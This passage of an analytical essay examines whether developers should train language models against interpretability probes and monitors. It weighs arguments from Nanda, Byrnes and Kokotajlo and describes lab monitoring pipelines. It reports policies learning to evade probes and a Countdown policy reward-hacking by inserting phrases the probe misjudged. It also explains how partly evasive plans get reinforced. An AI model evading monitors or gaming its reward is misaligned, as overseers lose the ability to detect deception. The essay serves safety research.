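Nanda answered that internals are a large category. If linear probes break, nonlinear ones may still work, and if all probes break, activation oracles might still work. These are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes using one to extract a secret word from a model trained to give hints about the word without stating it. Nobody yet knows whether training against a probe would also break activation oracles,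 and Nanda gives this as a reason to do the research.

The table supports Nanda on one point, since a new linear probe usually worked where the old one had failed. The commenter's argument about planning is stronger, though. A developer can't assume that a second tool will keep working just because it differs from the one used in training. The old probes at other layers also differed from the probe in the loss, and they failed along with it.

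The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. One critic in the same discussion expects laboratories to assume that a useful method causes no obfuscation until someone shows that it does, and thinks the burden should be reversed. Nanda thinks this would be easy to show, and would assign the work to a junior researcher. The result would be persuasive only if the damaged tool had an important use. Chains of thought are easy to read and plainly useful, so the case for protecting them was easier to win. Less depends on interpretability so far. Nanda regards its use in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental, with no conclusion depending on it.

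That fairly describes the tools Nanda had in mind, but the defence gets weaker as interpretability improves, because if probes become reliable enough to be worth training on, they will also be worth protecting.

In another exchange, about detached scores, one commenter expected reinforcement learning to do more damage than a loss penalty, because a gradient through one probe breaks only that probe, while a policy that learns to avoid triggering it will probably avoid triggering others too. The experiments on activations showed the opposite, but the concern is reasonable for text. When the Countdown policy learned to write "step by step" and "this works" in its wrong answers, it was exploiting something in the probe's training data, and any new probe fitted to the same data could make the same mistake. Refitting the probe on new labels from the policy's own answers would be the obvious remedy.

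Someone defending the research replied to this commenter that an ordinary reward model, which grades answers during training according to human preferences, is a language model with a linear layer on its last activations. It is therefore a probe, and developers have trained against such probes for years without obvious harm to interpretability. The comparison fits Goodfire's frozen reader well, because a reward model is also a separate network that the policy's updates don't change, but we can learn little from it about attached scores.

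### Byrnes's conditional defence

Byrnes accepts the objection for current language models and considers straightforward training on interpretability signals "almost definitely a very bad idea" for them. The exception would be if interpretability were good enough to detect every unwanted thought, which Byrnes thinks is unlikely.

The defence applies to a different design, modelled on the brain. A person can feel bad on learning that a friend far away is suffering. Byrnes infers that part of the brain's reward depends on the person's beliefs, so the brain must in some sense read those beliefs and use them in learning. Yet people don't usually lose the ability to know that a friend is suffering.

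Byrnes's explanation is that beliefs and desires are stored separately and learn from different signals. Beliefs improve by predicting what happens next. Desires assign a value to each thought or plan, and learn from reward. If an interpretability system reads the beliefs and feeds the reward, the reward directly changes the desires but not the beliefs that the system reads. In a language model, the same weights store both, so an update can change either.

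Less than two weeks after publishing, Byrnes added a correction. The learning process would not create a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm. But if the system tries such a plan by chance, the plan earns more reward than one that sets off the alarm, so it becomes more common. A plan that only partly evades the alarm can be improved step by step in the same way. Byrnes still thinks the design is "much less obviously doomed" than the version for language models.

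A detached score with a frozen reader gives a language model part of this separation, since no update can alter the activations that determine the reward. The correction also describes how this setup failed. The Countdown policy and the policies of Wong and colleagues happened to produce text that the probe misjudged, and reinforcement learning made that text more common. A commenter suggested getting the rest of the separation by updating only the weights responsible for desires, but added that it is unclear whether a language model has such weights or could feasibly be trained to have them.

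### Keeping one measure back

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a rule that both sides could accept. Developers may train on some measures of alignment, but they should set at least one aside and train neither on it nor on anything remotely similar. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post from April 2026, similarly argues that a measure is much more useful for evaluation if it plays no part in training, so developers need to work out which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. It also cites a few results suggesting that training against measures may be safe if they are strong and diverse enough.

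"Similar" can mean two things here. Optimising one measure can degrade the other, as happened with the probes at different layers, or the two can have the same blind spots, even if neither degrades. In the example with 100 models, training left 30 undetected cheats. A second detector that catches 80% of cheats, whether or not the first one missed them, would find 24 of these. One that misses exactly what the first one misses would find none, although it would have looked just as accurate before training.

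Either kind of similarity between detectors can be measured, but for most pairs nobody has done so. Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency experiment is a useful template. The policy learned to evade the classifier but not the probe held out of training, so the two detectors had different blind spots on that task. The reverse test, training against a probe and checking with a good text classifier, would be as informative.

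Training without a monitor may also make models easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for chains of thought that are informative about its final output. The reward needs no labels and does not depend on whether the output is good, so the model gains nothing by hiding bad outputs. In models whose reasoning had not been damaged beforehand, this training helped both text monitors and probes predict unsafe answers more accurately.

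### What laboratories and companies do

Large laboratories already use probes as monitors, which is the use that the objection is meant to protect. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind run a probe as the first stage of their defences against jailbreaks, because it costs far less than a language model that reads every conversation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, then a model that reviews what they flag, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. The document also identifies a separate problem, which is how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

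OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training as one of its main sources of evidence, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits. A laboratory that relies on such monitoring has good reason to check whether its training signals and monitors are similar in Kokotajlo's sense.

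Nanda would be surprised if frontier laboratories trained on internals in the near future, because changing their highly optimised training systems is a nuisance and only a large gain would justify it. A commenter disagreed, estimating that adding a probe score to the reward would take a few days of work. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", but thought that retraining the probe during the run would be considerably harder. If the commenter is right, detached scores are the easiest form to implement. They have also damaged probes the least.

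The commercial pressure is easier to see at Goodfire, which sells an interpretability platform called Silico. In September 2026 Goodfire wrote that it was researching how its probes could keep models from learning to reward hack. Some critics accept the research but object to what they take to be the business plan, selling frontier laboratories help with training on internals. One could not see where else investors expected Goodfire to earn more than $1.2 billion in future profits. Nanda doubted that this was the plan, because there are only about five such customers and each could rediscover the methods itself. Companies that fine-tune open models seemed a more likely market.

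This interest is also relevant to the evidence. Goodfire ran the experiment on false claims, and Fel and colleagues also work there, so the company produced most of the rows in the table above. Their paper does report the failures of attached scores, erasure and long training runs, and its main finding about attached scores agrees with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results. The favourable claim, that a detached score leaves the original probe usable, most needs checking by others because the longest independent experiments found exceptions to it.

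### Conditions under which the practice is justified

The practice is safest when a failure would show in the model's text. Nanda gives the examples of training a coding model to stop wrapping everything in error handlers, or a chatbot to adapt to a user's language and culture. If the probe stops working, people will notice the old behavior return, and nobody was relying on that probe to catch a dangerous model. Training against false claims is a harder case but still reasonable, because a developer can pay to have a sample of the model's claims checked against the web.

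For more serious uses, the developer should choose the held-out check before training starts, and test whether it misses the same things as the training signal. After training, a newly fitted probe is a better test than the old one or related probes. The test run has to be about as long as the real one, because probes that were sound after 50 updates were not always sound after 400. Fel and colleagues leave open whether any of their results will hold in frontier models.

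A detached score on a frozen copy is the best-supported way to keep the original probe working. However, it cannot reward a model for its reasons, which is the most attractive use of internals. To do that, the developer has to read the internals of the model being trained, which can drift, and a mistake in that reading would not show up in the answers.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, hopes to close this gap with better detectors. It argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* that detectors which hold up under adversarial pressure could help make models aligned as well as detect when they are not. That is a demanding condition, and Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector even on models that nobody has trained against it. Until a detector passes that easier test, training a frontier model on its score would risk losing the use of a check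 that developers may later need, and the score may not measure honesty at all.
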